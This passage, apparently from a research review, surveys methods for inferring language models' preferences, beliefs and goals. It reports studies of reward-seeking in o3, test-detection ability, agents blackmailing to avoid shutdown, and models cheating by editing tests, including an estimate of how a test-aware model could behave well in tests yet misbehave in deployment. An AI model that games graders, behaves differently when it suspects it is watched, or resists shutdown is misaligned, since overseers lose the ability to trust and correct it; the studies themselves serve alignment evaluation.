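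The fit was better for larger language models. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples contained a cycle, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. Some fitted utilities were disturbing. GPT-4o's implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense".

#### What held-out accuracy tests

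Researchers usually test a fitted utility function by holding out some pairs of outcomes and predicting the model's choices between them. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) did this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* for seven language models and four kinds of outcome: saving people of various religions, saving people of various countries, saving animals, and enacting policies. They fitted a separate utility function for each model and kind of outcome, 28 in all. The functions predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average, and the worst predicted 88.9%.

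This tests consistency, as did the test that Brown and Young's maze agents passed. In the largest set, 168 outcomes form 14,028 pairs, of which Zhou and Ackerman held out 701. Every outcome in a held-out pair also appears in many other pairs, and the question is always the same, so high accuracy shows only that a model's answers to that question are consistent with each other.

Part of the accuracy also comes from easy comparisons. In three of the four sets, the outcomes differ in how many lives they save, and the models almost always ranked saving more members of a group above saving fewer. Easy comparisons can't account for all of the accuracy, because the policies in the fourth set don't specify numbers of lives saved, and the utilities still predicted 92.1% of choices between them.

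Consistency in a model's preferences doesn't show that the model would act to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) checked their method by asking five models to rank names alphabetically, which the models did almost perfectly. A utility function would predict pairwise choices in that task extremely well, but that wouldn't show that the models want things whose names come early in the alphabet.

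Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting from a particular museum a model would save from a fire. The largest models chose the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. These questions don't limit the model to two options, but they still test only its stated choices.

### Writing for a preferred outcome

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models would write better when a preferred outcome depended on it. They told each model that it was entering a competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its text won. The tasks were to write an essay, a grant proposal abstract or a technical incident report, or to translate a Chinese passage into English.

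Each model did each task twice, with prompts that differed only in the outcome. One outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two texts without seeing the prompts. They judged each pair in both orders, and the majority decided. There were 75 pairs for every combination of model, task and kind of outcome, or 8,400 comparisons in total. More than half ended in ties, which the win rates leave out.

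Zhou and Ackerman ran three more contrasts to test whether anything in the prompt could change the quality of the writing. The last column of the table, calculated from the win rates, shows how much an observer who knew the win rate would gain over a coin toss when predicting the winner.

| First prompt | Second prompt | Wins for the first | 95% interval | Gain over a coin toss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
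| Preferred outcome | Dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% | 0.0003 |
| Direct request for strong effort | No such request | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% | 0.15 |
| "You are world-class" at the task | "You are skilled" at the task | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% | 0.03 |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% | 0.02 |

The utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, and a forecast with that accuracy gains 0.48 nats. Almost none of that gain remained when Zhou and Ackerman used the same utilities to predict the quality of writing. The preferred outcome didn't produce a reliable improvement in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while asking for effort did in 25.

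The texts themselves show the same difference. Asking for effort made essays 17 words longer on average and deepened their arguments, whereas a preferred outcome added 0.3 words. Grant abstracts were about five words longer when the outcome was preferred, but neither this nor any other effect of a preferred outcome was significant after correction for the number of features tested.

Several explanations for the null result are poorly supported. The odds of a win rose by only 3% per unit of utility, with an interval from −7% to +14%, whereas a clearer rise would be expected if the utility gaps had simply been too small. The tenth of pairs with the largest gaps did have the highest win rate, 57.3%, but win rates didn't rise steadily towards it. The models could have written better, because the request for effort easily beat the ordinary prompt, while a preferred outcome did no better than that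 prompt. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference either.

### A wrong utility function or an unconvincing incentive

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the elicited preferences "affirmatively do not serve as behavioral incentives". On this view, the utility function is a spurious goal. It predicts the model's answers to questions about outcomes because answering them requires ranking the outcomes, but it fails to predict what the model does on other tasks.

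A model could also have the fitted preferences and not believe that its essay will affect anything. Let c be the probability it gives to the sponsor being real, and let Δ be the amount by which extra effort would raise its chance of winning. The additional incentive to try harder for the preferred outcome is then

c × Δ × (utility of the preferred outcome − utility of the other)

The average gap in Zhou and Ackerman's pairs was 2.18 units. If c is 0.01 and Δ is 0.1, the additional incentive is about 0.002 units, too small to have a measurable effect. The utility function would then be correct and would predict the null result. As with Bellot and colleagues' medical AI, an observer who knows the system's utilities but not its beliefs can't predict what it will do. A forced choice avoids this problem because the model is told to suppose that its answer determines the outcome.

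The result for harmful outcomes is evidence against the idea that the models simply didn't believe the prompt. In the same kind of competition, they wrote worse texts when harmful outcomes were at stake, so they were at least responding to what the prompt said about consequences. But they may not have believed it. Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, and such training could make a model write less well whenever harmful content appears, whether or not it believes the sponsor.

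The wording of the prompts may also have mattered. They described the outcome, then instructed the model to focus solely on the task and not mention the sponsor, and ended with the request for effort. A model that follows instructions closely might discount the outcome because of this wording alone, although the harmful outcomes had an effect despite similar wording.

Predictions of writing quality based on the fitted utilities would have been wrong under either explanation. But if disbelief is the reason, the same preferences could start to affect behaviour once a model has real control over such outcomes. The experiment can't rule this out, because it didn't vary how believable the sponsor was. Zhou and Ackerman also didn't test the most capable models available, and they accept that preferences might affect behaviour in settings they didn't try.

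### Advice, refusals and performance

Slama and colleagues studied more ordinary situations, in which a user asks for advice or help. They measured the preferences of five leading models over 72 potential donation recipients, using pairwise choices and direct rankings. The two methods produced very similar rankings, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order.

The models' preferences closely predicted their donation advice. When a user asked which of two recipients to give to, the order implied by the advice had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 with the model's own preferences. When a user asked how to divide $100,000, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. Nobody had told the models to act on their preferences, but the pairwise prompt acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged them to. The task is also very close to the original question,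 since ranking one charity above another is in effect choosing where to send the money.

The refusals are more informative, because a model can rank one recipient above another and still be equally willing to answer questions about both. All five models refused more often when the question involved recipients they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Three of the models also gave different reasons, calling the choice a personal decision in 51–61% of refusals involving the least preferred recipients and in 96–99% of those involving the most preferred. A user who saw only the stated reason would not learn that the refusal was related to the model's ranking.

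Preferences did not, however, consistently predict task performance. Slama and colleagues gave the models yes-or-no questions about short passages and told them that correct answers would win money for a particular recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear pattern. For the model with the strongest correlation, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred. In the same task, one model refused more often for recipients it ranked low, while another refused more often for recipients it ranked high.

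The models were also given software tools and longer tasks, such as finding information online and solving computer security challenges. None did significantly better for its five favourite recipients than for its five least favourite. Slama and colleagues caution that these tests were too small to detect a slight effect.

They suggest two explanations. Training to be helpful may make a model do its best for the user whatever it thinks of the recipient. If so, its preferences could reappear where that training is weaker or the situation is ambiguous. Or the preferences may be associations learned from text, which are enough to produce a consistent ranking but not to drive deliberate action. The study kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so it provides little evidence about what the models might do after planning.

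### Preferences fitted in games

An observer could either estimate a model's preferences from its behaviour in situations where several motives conflict, or ask about them one at a time. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) did both in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They had three language models play three games with a scripted partner, in which the players contribute to a public good, try to avert a shared loss, or draw on a resource that can run out. The models also completed 15 standard tests of preferences, such as dividing money between themselves and someone else.

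The same utility function applies in all the games and tests:

U = m × [(1 − a) × own money + a × partner's money] − e × |difference in money| + v × environmental benefit

The weights measure how much the model values money (m), the share of that value it places on its partner's money (a), equality (e) and the environment (v). Suppose contributing a token costs a player 0.6 tokens and gives its partner 0.8. A player that cares only about money, its own and its partner's, should contribute if 0.8a is more than 0.6(1 − a), that is, if a is above 0.43.

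Contributions don't always reveal generosity, though. If the partner copies the player's previous move, a contribution that loses the player 0.6 now gains it 0.8 in the next round. A selfish player will then contribute if it plans ahead, but not if it considers only the current round. Abels and colleagues therefore also fitted β and four other numbers that describe how each model decides: how much it discounts later rounds, how often it looks only one round ahead, whether it tends to repeat its last move, and how often it chooses at random. Without these, they might have mistaken a habit or a lack of foresight for a preference.

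The utility functions from the standard tests didn't consistently predict what the language models did in the games, but models of behaviour fitted in one game still helped predict behaviour in the others. However, most of the tests used personas, which are instructions in the prompt to care about something, such as the environment or the language model's own payoff. The same instruction was present in every game, so some of the transfer between games may come from it rather than from a lasting preference. The instruction can't be the whole explanation, because the standard tests used the same personas and still didn't consistently predict behaviour in the games.

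### One belief behind many decisions

The best evidence of transfer concerns beliefs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) examined whether one number, interpreted as a model's degree of belief, could predict many of its decisions about the same case. They used 500 cases in each of three domains: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher result.

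For each case, the model received 16 separate prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, and the other 13 asked for a decision. Most of the decision prompts came in matched sets of three. One might say to act if the probability is above 20%, another might offer a bet that wins four points if the event occurs and loses one if it doesn't, and the third might say that missing a real case is four times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who maximises expected value should act at the same threshold in all three.

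If z is the model's belief and τ is the threshold that the prompt implies, the predicted probability of acting is

log [P(act) / P(not act)] = α + β × [ log(z / (1 − z)) − log(τ / (1 − τ)) ]

With α = 0 and β = 5, a model that assigns an event a 30% probability acts 94% of the time when the threshold is 20% and 32% of the time when the threshold is one third.

Smolin and Wilder fitted α and β in two of the domains and predicted decisions in the third. In other tests, they left out one of the three ways of presenting the decision, or predicted decisions where both the presentation and the domain were new. For the most capable models, these predictions accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation in decisions (pooled R² of 0.6 to 0.8).

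Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. Their thresholds depended on how the choice was presented, and they often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to follow the equivalent rule. This difference largely disappeared in the strongest models.

This is a success for frozen prediction, but the observer carries only α and β over to the new domain and estimates z afresh from some of the model's other answers about the same patient or player. The prompts also state the payoffs, so the observer doesn't have to infer the model's preferences. Some of the success therefore reflects how well capable models follow instructions about when to act. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, by Yamin, Tang and colleagues, proposes a method that could be used when the observer doesn't know the payoffs. The observer asks a model for its probabilities as well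 as its choices, and then works out which payoffs would best explain the choices.

The belief also depends partly on the conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences in the preceding reasoning. A belief measured in one conversation will usually predict decisions less well in another, even with the same model and case. All of the decisions were single choices, so the study leaves open whether a belief would predict a long series of actions as well.

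### Whether goal-directedness is stable across tasks

How hard a model works towards a goal might also be stable from task to task, even if its preferences among outcomes aren't. Performance alone can't show this, because a model may fail for lack of ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* allows for ability by comparing three levels of performance:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (full use of abilities − random)

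In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, and it can take as many noisy measurements of their heights as it likes. Suppose picking blocks at random gives 15 cm on average, the model's measuring skill would allow 16.2 cm, and it achieves 15.9 cm. Its score is its gain over random picking divided by the gain its skill would allow, or 0.9 / 1.2 = 0.75. Its measuring skill is estimated in a separate test where measuring is the only task.

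In March and April 2025, the study tested eight models on four tasks involving measurement, planning and building. Most were not fully goal-directed, often because they stopped measuring too soon. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro's output included a remark that it should probably measure each block several times, but the model measured each one only once and built a poor tower.

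The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks and on two other tests of persistence, such as whether a model would rebuild a tower after it fell. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but didn't bring it close to full use of its abilities.

Goal-directedness seems to carry over between these tasks, though they all use the same simulated blocks and the prompt always states the goal. The measure also assumes that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones, since otherwise the separate tests would understate their abilities. A stable order among eight models is also a much weaker prediction than a utility function should provide, because it suggests which model is likely to stop measuring first but can't be used to predict what any of them would do if nobody gave it a goal.

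### From questionnaires to agents

In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that answers to short questions poorly predict what a model will do as an agent. Their criticism includes the work on fitted utilities. An agent consists of a language model and a *scaffold*, software that feeds the model information, carries out its commands and stores its notes.

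They identify four differences between answering a question and acting as an agent:

- **Inputs:** a question states the relevant facts in a few sentences, while an agent has to find them among emails, files and messages.
- **Outputs:** a question usually offers a few fixed answers, while an agent builds up its own course of action from small steps.
- **Interaction:** an agent sees the results of what it does and adapts.
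- **Processing:** the scaffold prompts the model to plan and gives it a memory.

An observer who infers an agent's behaviour from a questionnaire must assume that none of these differences matters much. An agent could face a moral choice that no message identifies as moral.

Some of the evidence is only indirectly relevant. Tools raised one model's accuracy on questions about dates to 27.3%, compared with 3.9% for a similar model without them, but this shows only that agents can do more, not that they have different preferences. More direct evidence comes from studies in which language models refused harmful requests in conversation but often carried out the same requests when acting as agents. In another study, standard training made a misaligned model behave well in conversations but not when it acted as an agent.

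Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young acknowledge that the evidence is preliminary and the question is still open. Their argument shows that inferring a model's actions from its answers needs support, but not that the inference always fails. Slama and colleagues ran one of the few direct checks, using software tools, and found no effect of measured preferences.

### What separates the successes from the failures

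Similarity between the measurement and the new task explains some of the results. Donation advice is almost the same question as the one that revealed the preferences, while writing a good essay is a very different task. But Abels and colleagues' standard tests and games both concern how to divide money and benefits, and predictions from one to the other were still unreliable.

A better explanation may be how directly the new choice depends on what the observer measured. A model that has to recommend one of two charities needs some way to rank them. A model that has to decide whether to screen a patient needs an estimate of the risk, and Smolin and Wilder's prompts supply everything else. But in the competitions and the reading questions, a model can do what the prompt asks without considering the outcome. The outcome would matter only if the model worked out that a better text makes the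 preferred outcome more likely and then changed how well it wrote. The observer has to assume both steps in addition to the utility function.

This would also explain why models respond to harmful outcomes and refuse some requests about donations. Developers train models to react directly to certain content, so these responses don't require reasoning about consequences.

No study has tested this explanation by varying only how directly a choice depends on an outcome, and there is evidence against it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite experiments in which agents from all the leading developers used blackmail to avoid being shut down, in up to 96% of cases, although the users' requests were harmless. In those experiments, an outcome that nobody had asked the model to consider changed what it did, so a null result for charities and essays is weak evidence about outcomes that concern the model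 itself.

### Tests and deployment as different distributions

All of these measurements took place in tests, but observers usually want to know what a model will do in real use. If a model can tell tests from real use, moving from one to the other is a distributional shift. A model that suspects it is being tested might also doubt that a sponsor will fund anything, which is one possible cause of the disbelief in Zhou and Ackerman's competitions.

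In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 language models can distinguish tests from real use. They collected 413 records of models taking tests and 333 of models in real use, including conversations and coding sessions. Each model read the records and answered up to five questions about whether each one came from a test. A record's score was the share of answers that identified it as a test.

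They improved on earlier work in two ways. Because questions that work well for one model can work badly for another, they used a fifth of the records to choose the best questions for each model. They also found that every model that judged the records rated those of Claude models as more like real use. The model that produced a record accounted for 11% of the variation in scores for real use, so mixing sources could distort the comparison. Li and colleagues partly corrected for this.

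They report the results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test scores higher than a randomly chosen record of real use, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families scored highest in its family.

Some of this ability may come from the kind of task rather than from signs that the setting is artificial. Conversations made up 76% of the tests but only 56% of the records of real use, so a rule that labels every conversation a test would score 0.60. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes awareness that comes from the task from awareness that comes from the simulated environment. A more realistic simulation can reduce awareness that comes from the environment, but awareness that comes from the task may be unavoidable.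 Nobody currently uses these models in many dangerous situations, so a model that meets one has good reason to suspect a test.

The scores measure how well models can distinguish tests from real use when asked, not whether they do so unprompted while working or act differently as a result. They still allow a rough estimate of how badly a test could mislead an observer. Suppose a model rates how likely each situation is to be a test, and its ratings for tests and for real use follow normal distributions with the same spread. Suppose also that it behaves well when the rating is above some cutoff and misbehaves otherwise. If it recognises 90% of tests and has an AUROC of 0.89, it will mistake 33% of real situations for tests, so it will misbehave in 10% of tests and 67% of real situations. With an AUROC of 0.76 and the same recognition rate, it would misbehave in 39% of real situations. In both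 cases, a utility function fitted to the test results would describe a model that behaves well 90% of the time.

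## Testing goals with interventions and by looking inside the model

If a model behaves well in tests because it recognises them, more tests of the same kind won't reveal this. An observer can change one feature of the situation and see whether the behaviour changes as it would if the model had the supposed goal. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such interventions might separate true goals, which predict behaviour across distributional shifts, from spurious ones. They also see advantages in reading a system's goals from its internal workings, though in 2024 they judged behavioural methods more tractable.

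### Agents as systems that adapt

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system whose policy would change if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because they point out that it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares that chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and choosing left gets it 30% of the time, so a mouse that wants cheese goes right. The observer then makes four changes and lets the mouse get used to each one over many runs:

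1. The observer puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time. Going left now succeeds 70% of the time, and the mouse switches. Its choice therefore depends on where the cheese is.
2. The observer puts the cheese back and changes the ice so that the mouse slips to the wrong side 75% of the time. The mouse switches again, so its choice also depends on how its moves affect its position.
3. The observer hands out cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up, and changes the ice once more. The mouse no longer responds to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means to the cheese.
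4. The observer carries the mouse to a random square whatever it chooses, and moves the cheese. The mouse doesn't respond to this either, so it was choosing its moves for their effects.

The observer concludes that the move is a decision, the cheese is the goal and the position is only a means to it. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) can't confirm that the position is a means rather than a goal, because a mouse that can get cheese only by reaching the right square scores at least as high for reaching the square as for getting the cheese.

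Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure identifies every decision and goal correctly under certain assumptions, mainly that agents respond optimally to every change, that they never switch between equally good options without a reason, and that the observer can make any change the test requires. The test can also be laborious. To show that a system ignores one of ten features, each with two settings, the observer may have to vary that feature under all 512 combinations of the other nine.

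A failure to adapt is also ambiguous, since the mouse may simply not have noticed the change.

#### Training as part of the system

The result of the test depends on whether the system includes the process that created it. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, an installed thermostat would keep turning it on when the room got cold, so by the definition the thermostat isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues similarly say that a reinforcement learning policy that no longer learns generally isn't an agent, but the training process is.

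In CoinRun, an example of goal misgeneralisation, agents ran past the coin to the end of the level because the coin had always been there in training. If the coin had been elsewhere in the training levels, the agents would have learned to go to it. A test that moves the coin and retrains the agents would therefore identify the coin as their goal. That describes the training process reasonably well but wrongly predicts what the trained agents do. To predict their behaviour, an observer has to intervene after training and change things the agents can detect.

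Including a system's creation process in the analysis can still reveal goal-directed behaviour that a description of the finished system leaves out. One proposal for safer content recommenders was to reward them for clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that they would gain nothing by changing those opinions. Kenton and colleagues note that developers usually build such a model from past clicks. If people responded differently to recommendations, the click data would change, which would change the model and then the recommender's policy. The system as a whole thus adapts to how its recommendations influence people, so by this test it influences them in a goal-directed way.

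#### Objections from the authors of MEG

Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt worked on both *Discovering Agents* and the later paper on MEG, which lists several objections to the earlier one. The most serious concerns what counts as a change in how the world works. In the icy example, the probability that the cheese is on the right is a *mechanism*, a setting that stays fixed over many runs while the mouse learns it. In the simpler example, the mouse sees which side the cheese is on. In both, a fact about the cheese affects the mouse's choice and whether that choice succeeds, so the causal structure is the same. But the test finds an agent only if someone has labelled that fact as a mechanism, and Kenton and colleagues don't define what makes something a mechanism.

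MacDermott and colleagues also object that the test gives a yes-or-no answer, so a mouse that responds slightly to the cheese counts the same as one that always follows it. The test also requires the goal to be one of the variables in the observer's model, and they consider it more theoretical than practical. MEG itself depends on the distribution, so they suggest computing it on *interventional distributions*, the situations that arise after the observer changes something.

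### Scoring behaviour under interventions

Nobody appears to have published such a computation. The closest work may be *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024), which treats differences between experts at the same task as if they were interventions and looks for a utility function that fits all the experts. It reports better generalisation under certain kinds of shift but doesn't measure goal-directedness.

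One way to define an interventional score is to choose a list of interventions, give each a weight wᵢ, and require a single utility function and a single β to predict the behaviour under all of them:

score = max over β of Σᵢ wᵢ × E_π,ᵢ [ Σₜ ( log π_β,ᵢ(aₜ | sₜ) − log(1/|A|) ) ]

Here π_β,ᵢ is the soft-optimal policy for the environment after intervention i. The observer could also compute MEG separately for each intervention, using the best β for that intervention, and average the results. The two methods can give completely different results.

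| Behaviour | Two equally weighted interventions | Goal | Separate β, averaged | One β for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse that follows a light | Light always over the cheese; light always away from it | Light | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Mouse that follows a light | The same | Cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Mouse that always turns right, in region L | Cheese after right turns; cheese after left turns | Cheese | 6.93 | 0 |
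| Mouse A or mouse B | Start in L; start in R | Cheese | 3.47 | 1.31 |
| Mouse that turns right 75% of the time everywhere | Start in L; start in R | Cheese | 1.31 | 1.31 |

The interventions expose the spurious goal only if the observer keeps the prediction fixed across them. If the observer fits a separate β for each intervention, the light-following mouse looks just as directed at cheese as at light, because MEG ignores the sign of β. A single β can't be both positive and negative, so using one β for all the interventions reduces the score for cheese to 0.

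#### The two-region example

Mice A and B differ only at the fork. Without intervention, A scores 6.93 for cheese and B scores 0. If an observer starts half of each mouse's runs in region L and half in region R, both score 1.31.

The observer now learns about the part of mouse B's policy that never showed in its ordinary behaviour. The two scores are also equal, which is desirable because the policies agree in 38 of 39 states. But the forced start skips the fork, so the observer can't tell from it that mouse A will collect twice as much cheese as mouse B in ordinary use.

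The combined score of 1.31 also does not show where the behaviour is goal-directed. A mouse that turns right 75% of the time everywhere gets the same score, although it behaves quite differently from mouse A in both regions. Averaging the separate scores has the same problem, because a mouse that turns right 89% of the time everywhere would match the average of 3.47. An observer needs the score for each region to tell these mice apart. The difference also shows if the observer watches mouse A in L, predicts a 99% chance of a right turn at every step, and keeps that prediction fixed in R, where it does 16.1 nats worse than guessing.

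It also helps not to fix the utility function in advance. Under the half-and-half start, a function that assigns value to cheese only in L scores 3.47, compared with 1.31 for one that assigns value to cheese anywhere. The observer can tell from this gap that "wants cheese" is too simple a description of either mouse.

Even if the mice score perfectly in L, they may be turning right out of habit rather than seeking cheese. Starting them in different places can't rule this out, so the observer would have to put the cheese where left turns lead to it. If the mice kept turning right, the combined score for cheese would be 0, as in the third row of the table.

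#### Choosing the interventions

The score of 1.31 depends on starting half of the runs in each region. Other proportions can give any value from 0 to 6.93. More generally, *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* describes a family of interventions that can turn the distribution of a variable with finitely many values into any other distribution over those values. Choosing interventions and weights therefore amounts to choosing a distribution, and an observer has no neutral way to do this.

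Taking the lowest score over all possible interventions avoids having to choose weights, but the result is useless. One possible intervention removes the cheese altogether, and every policy then scores 0 for the cheese goal. The choice of interventions has to depend on the purpose of the test. Someone deciding whether to deploy a system might weight situations by how likely or dangerous they are in use. To compare two candidate goals, a tester should look for interventions under which the goals would lead to different behaviour, much as Villin and colleagues' algorithm looks for informative dynamics.

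### Changing what a model believes

Language models raise the same problem as the maze agents whose goal might have been either cheese or reward. Suppose a developer wants honest answers and the *grader*, the automated process that scores the model in training, rewards them. A model that does what the developer intends will then behave the same as one that does whatever the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by changing what the model believes about the grader. The paper calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour changes with those beliefs.

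Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't reliably make a model believe it. One model took the stated preference for a trap and deliberately did what the developer wanted instead. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained the models on invented articles, memos and transcripts, about 4,600 for each belief they wanted to instil. The documents describe what someone rewards or prefers but never how an AI model responds, so that the model can't simply imitate behaviour it has read about.

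Changing one belief at a time didn't work either. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain coding style may infer that users like it too, and adopt the style for their sake. Each test therefore uses two copies of the model and two parties with opposite preferences. For example, one copy learns that the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and that users prefer loops, while the other learns the reverse. The test measures how much the log-odds of using a list comprehension differ between the two copies.

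To see what this difference measures, suppose the influences on the log-odds add. Let b be the model's existing inclination towards the style, G the pull of the grader's preference and D the pull of the other party's. The log-odds are then b + G − D in the first copy and b − G + D in the second, so the difference is 2(G − D). The existing inclination cancels out, leaving only the difference between the two pulls. A result of zero could mean that the model ignores both preferences or gives them equal weight.

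#### Results

Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the developer's leadership. In most comparisons, the method correctly identified which party the model favoured. But the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The original model already favoured the grader, and this version had learned its new preference less thoroughly than the others.

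They then tested four stages of a single reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, without safety training. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European law about code style. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence relative to each of the others grew during training. The differences in influence between the other parties changed little, which suggests that the model hadn't just become more responsive to stated preferences in general.

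Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | G − D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.37 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 2.1 |

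The last column shows the result of applying the additive model to the reported rates. In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. A second task, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

The method also detected a difference in models from outside the study. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models in a way that taught them to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. Switching the grader's preference changed gpt-oss-120b's use of list comprehensions by an average of 33 percentage points before that training and 86 points after it. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, the change rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned to seek reward more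 strongly than Kimi K2.5.

#### What the intervention establishes

This is good evidence that "does what the developers intend" was a spurious goal for the late version of o3, at least on these tasks. It is also a stricter test than watching the model in more environments, because the two goals would now lead to opposite behaviour and the observer knows which belief changed.

But the experimenters can't be sure that they changed only the intended beliefs, or that the models used them. The early version of o3 broke its promise less often after either set of documents than before, probably because both sets made honesty more prominent. The models also failed to recall the documents in some environments, so a small effect might mean either that a model isn't reward-seeking or that it didn't recall the documents. This failure to recall may be why the increase over training was clear on short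 Python tasks but mixed on longer agentic ones.

Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the distribution they tested, mostly short coding tasks, and study only one training run in detail. A model may respond to graders in coding but not in conversation, so the result doesn't provide a utility function that is safe to use in other settings.

The method also does not show why a model follows the grader. The model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or seek approval to avoid modification and protect some other goal. The third step of Kenton and colleagues' test could in principle distinguish these motives, if experimenters could convince the model that the grader's verdict no longer had any consequences.

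### Evidence from inside the model

A system's internal states might reveal what it is tracking even when its behaviour doesn't. In 2024, Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera made an early attempt to measure goal-directedness this way. As Rajcic and Søgaard describe it, they trained classifiers to tell from a network's internal activity whether it had been trained with a sparse or a dense loss function, because they took sparsity to correspond to goal-directedness. Such a classifier can at best recognise which kind of loss function was used, so it would detect goal-directedness only if sparse loss functions and goal-directedness always go together.

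#### Decoding a language model's map

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined evidence from a model's behaviour with evidence from inside it in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid with walls and asked it to reach a goal square, one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. The model's moves were less accurate in grids that were larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting the map, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model wasn't relying on accidental features of the layout.

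To find out how the model represented the grid, the researchers trained a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts what is in a square from the model's internal activity and the square's coordinates. The best probe was correct about 70% of the time. It usually found the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, but it often marked several neighbouring squares as well and was less reliable for walls.

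Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on the decoded maps. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on its decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the true map, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded one, so the model may have been heading for the goal with a wrong idea of where things were. This check separates false beliefs from a lack of goal-directedness, which is often impossible from behaviour alone. However, the 57.9% figure would be more informative with a chance level for comparison. In an open grid, two of the four moves usually lead towards the goal, so many mistakes would be optimal even on a random map.

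Also, slightly fewer of the moves were optimal on the decoded map than on the true one, where about 87% were. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to using only the most likely square for the agent and for the goal. When they allowed several candidate squares, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the true map did, but this looser standard also made more moves count as optimal.

In another set of grids, when there was a key but no door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards it. Its instructions didn't explain this attraction, but Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Like a utility function, a probe covers only the variables that someone thought to include, and this one had no category for keys, so the decoded maps couldn't have revealed the attraction.

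#### Whether a probe escapes the problem

A probe is fitted to data from some distribution, so it can have the same weakness as a fitted utility function. Suppose the light-following mouse is a neural network in which one number is +1 when the light is on the right and −1 when it is on the left. If a researcher trains a probe while the light is always over the cheese, this number will predict the cheese's position perfectly, and the researcher may conclude that the mouse is tracking cheese. If the light is then always on the opposite side from the cheese, the probe will be wrong every time.

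The researcher could also flip the number itself. This would send the mouse to the other side, which would prove that the number controls the mouse's choice. It would not show whether the number stands for light or cheese. The researcher would still have to separate the light from the cheese in the environment to find that out.

Arghal and colleagues' results also show that a probe can read information from a place in the model where changing it has no effect. They tried *activation patching*, which replaces part of a model's internal activity with activity recorded on a different input, here a grid with the agent or the goal in another square. Patching a single layer at the positions where the probe had read the map didn't change the model's moves. The moves changed only when they patched all the layers at once, at the positions that held the grid or those just before the model gave its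 move. The decoded map may therefore be a by-product of the computation that selects the moves rather than part of it.

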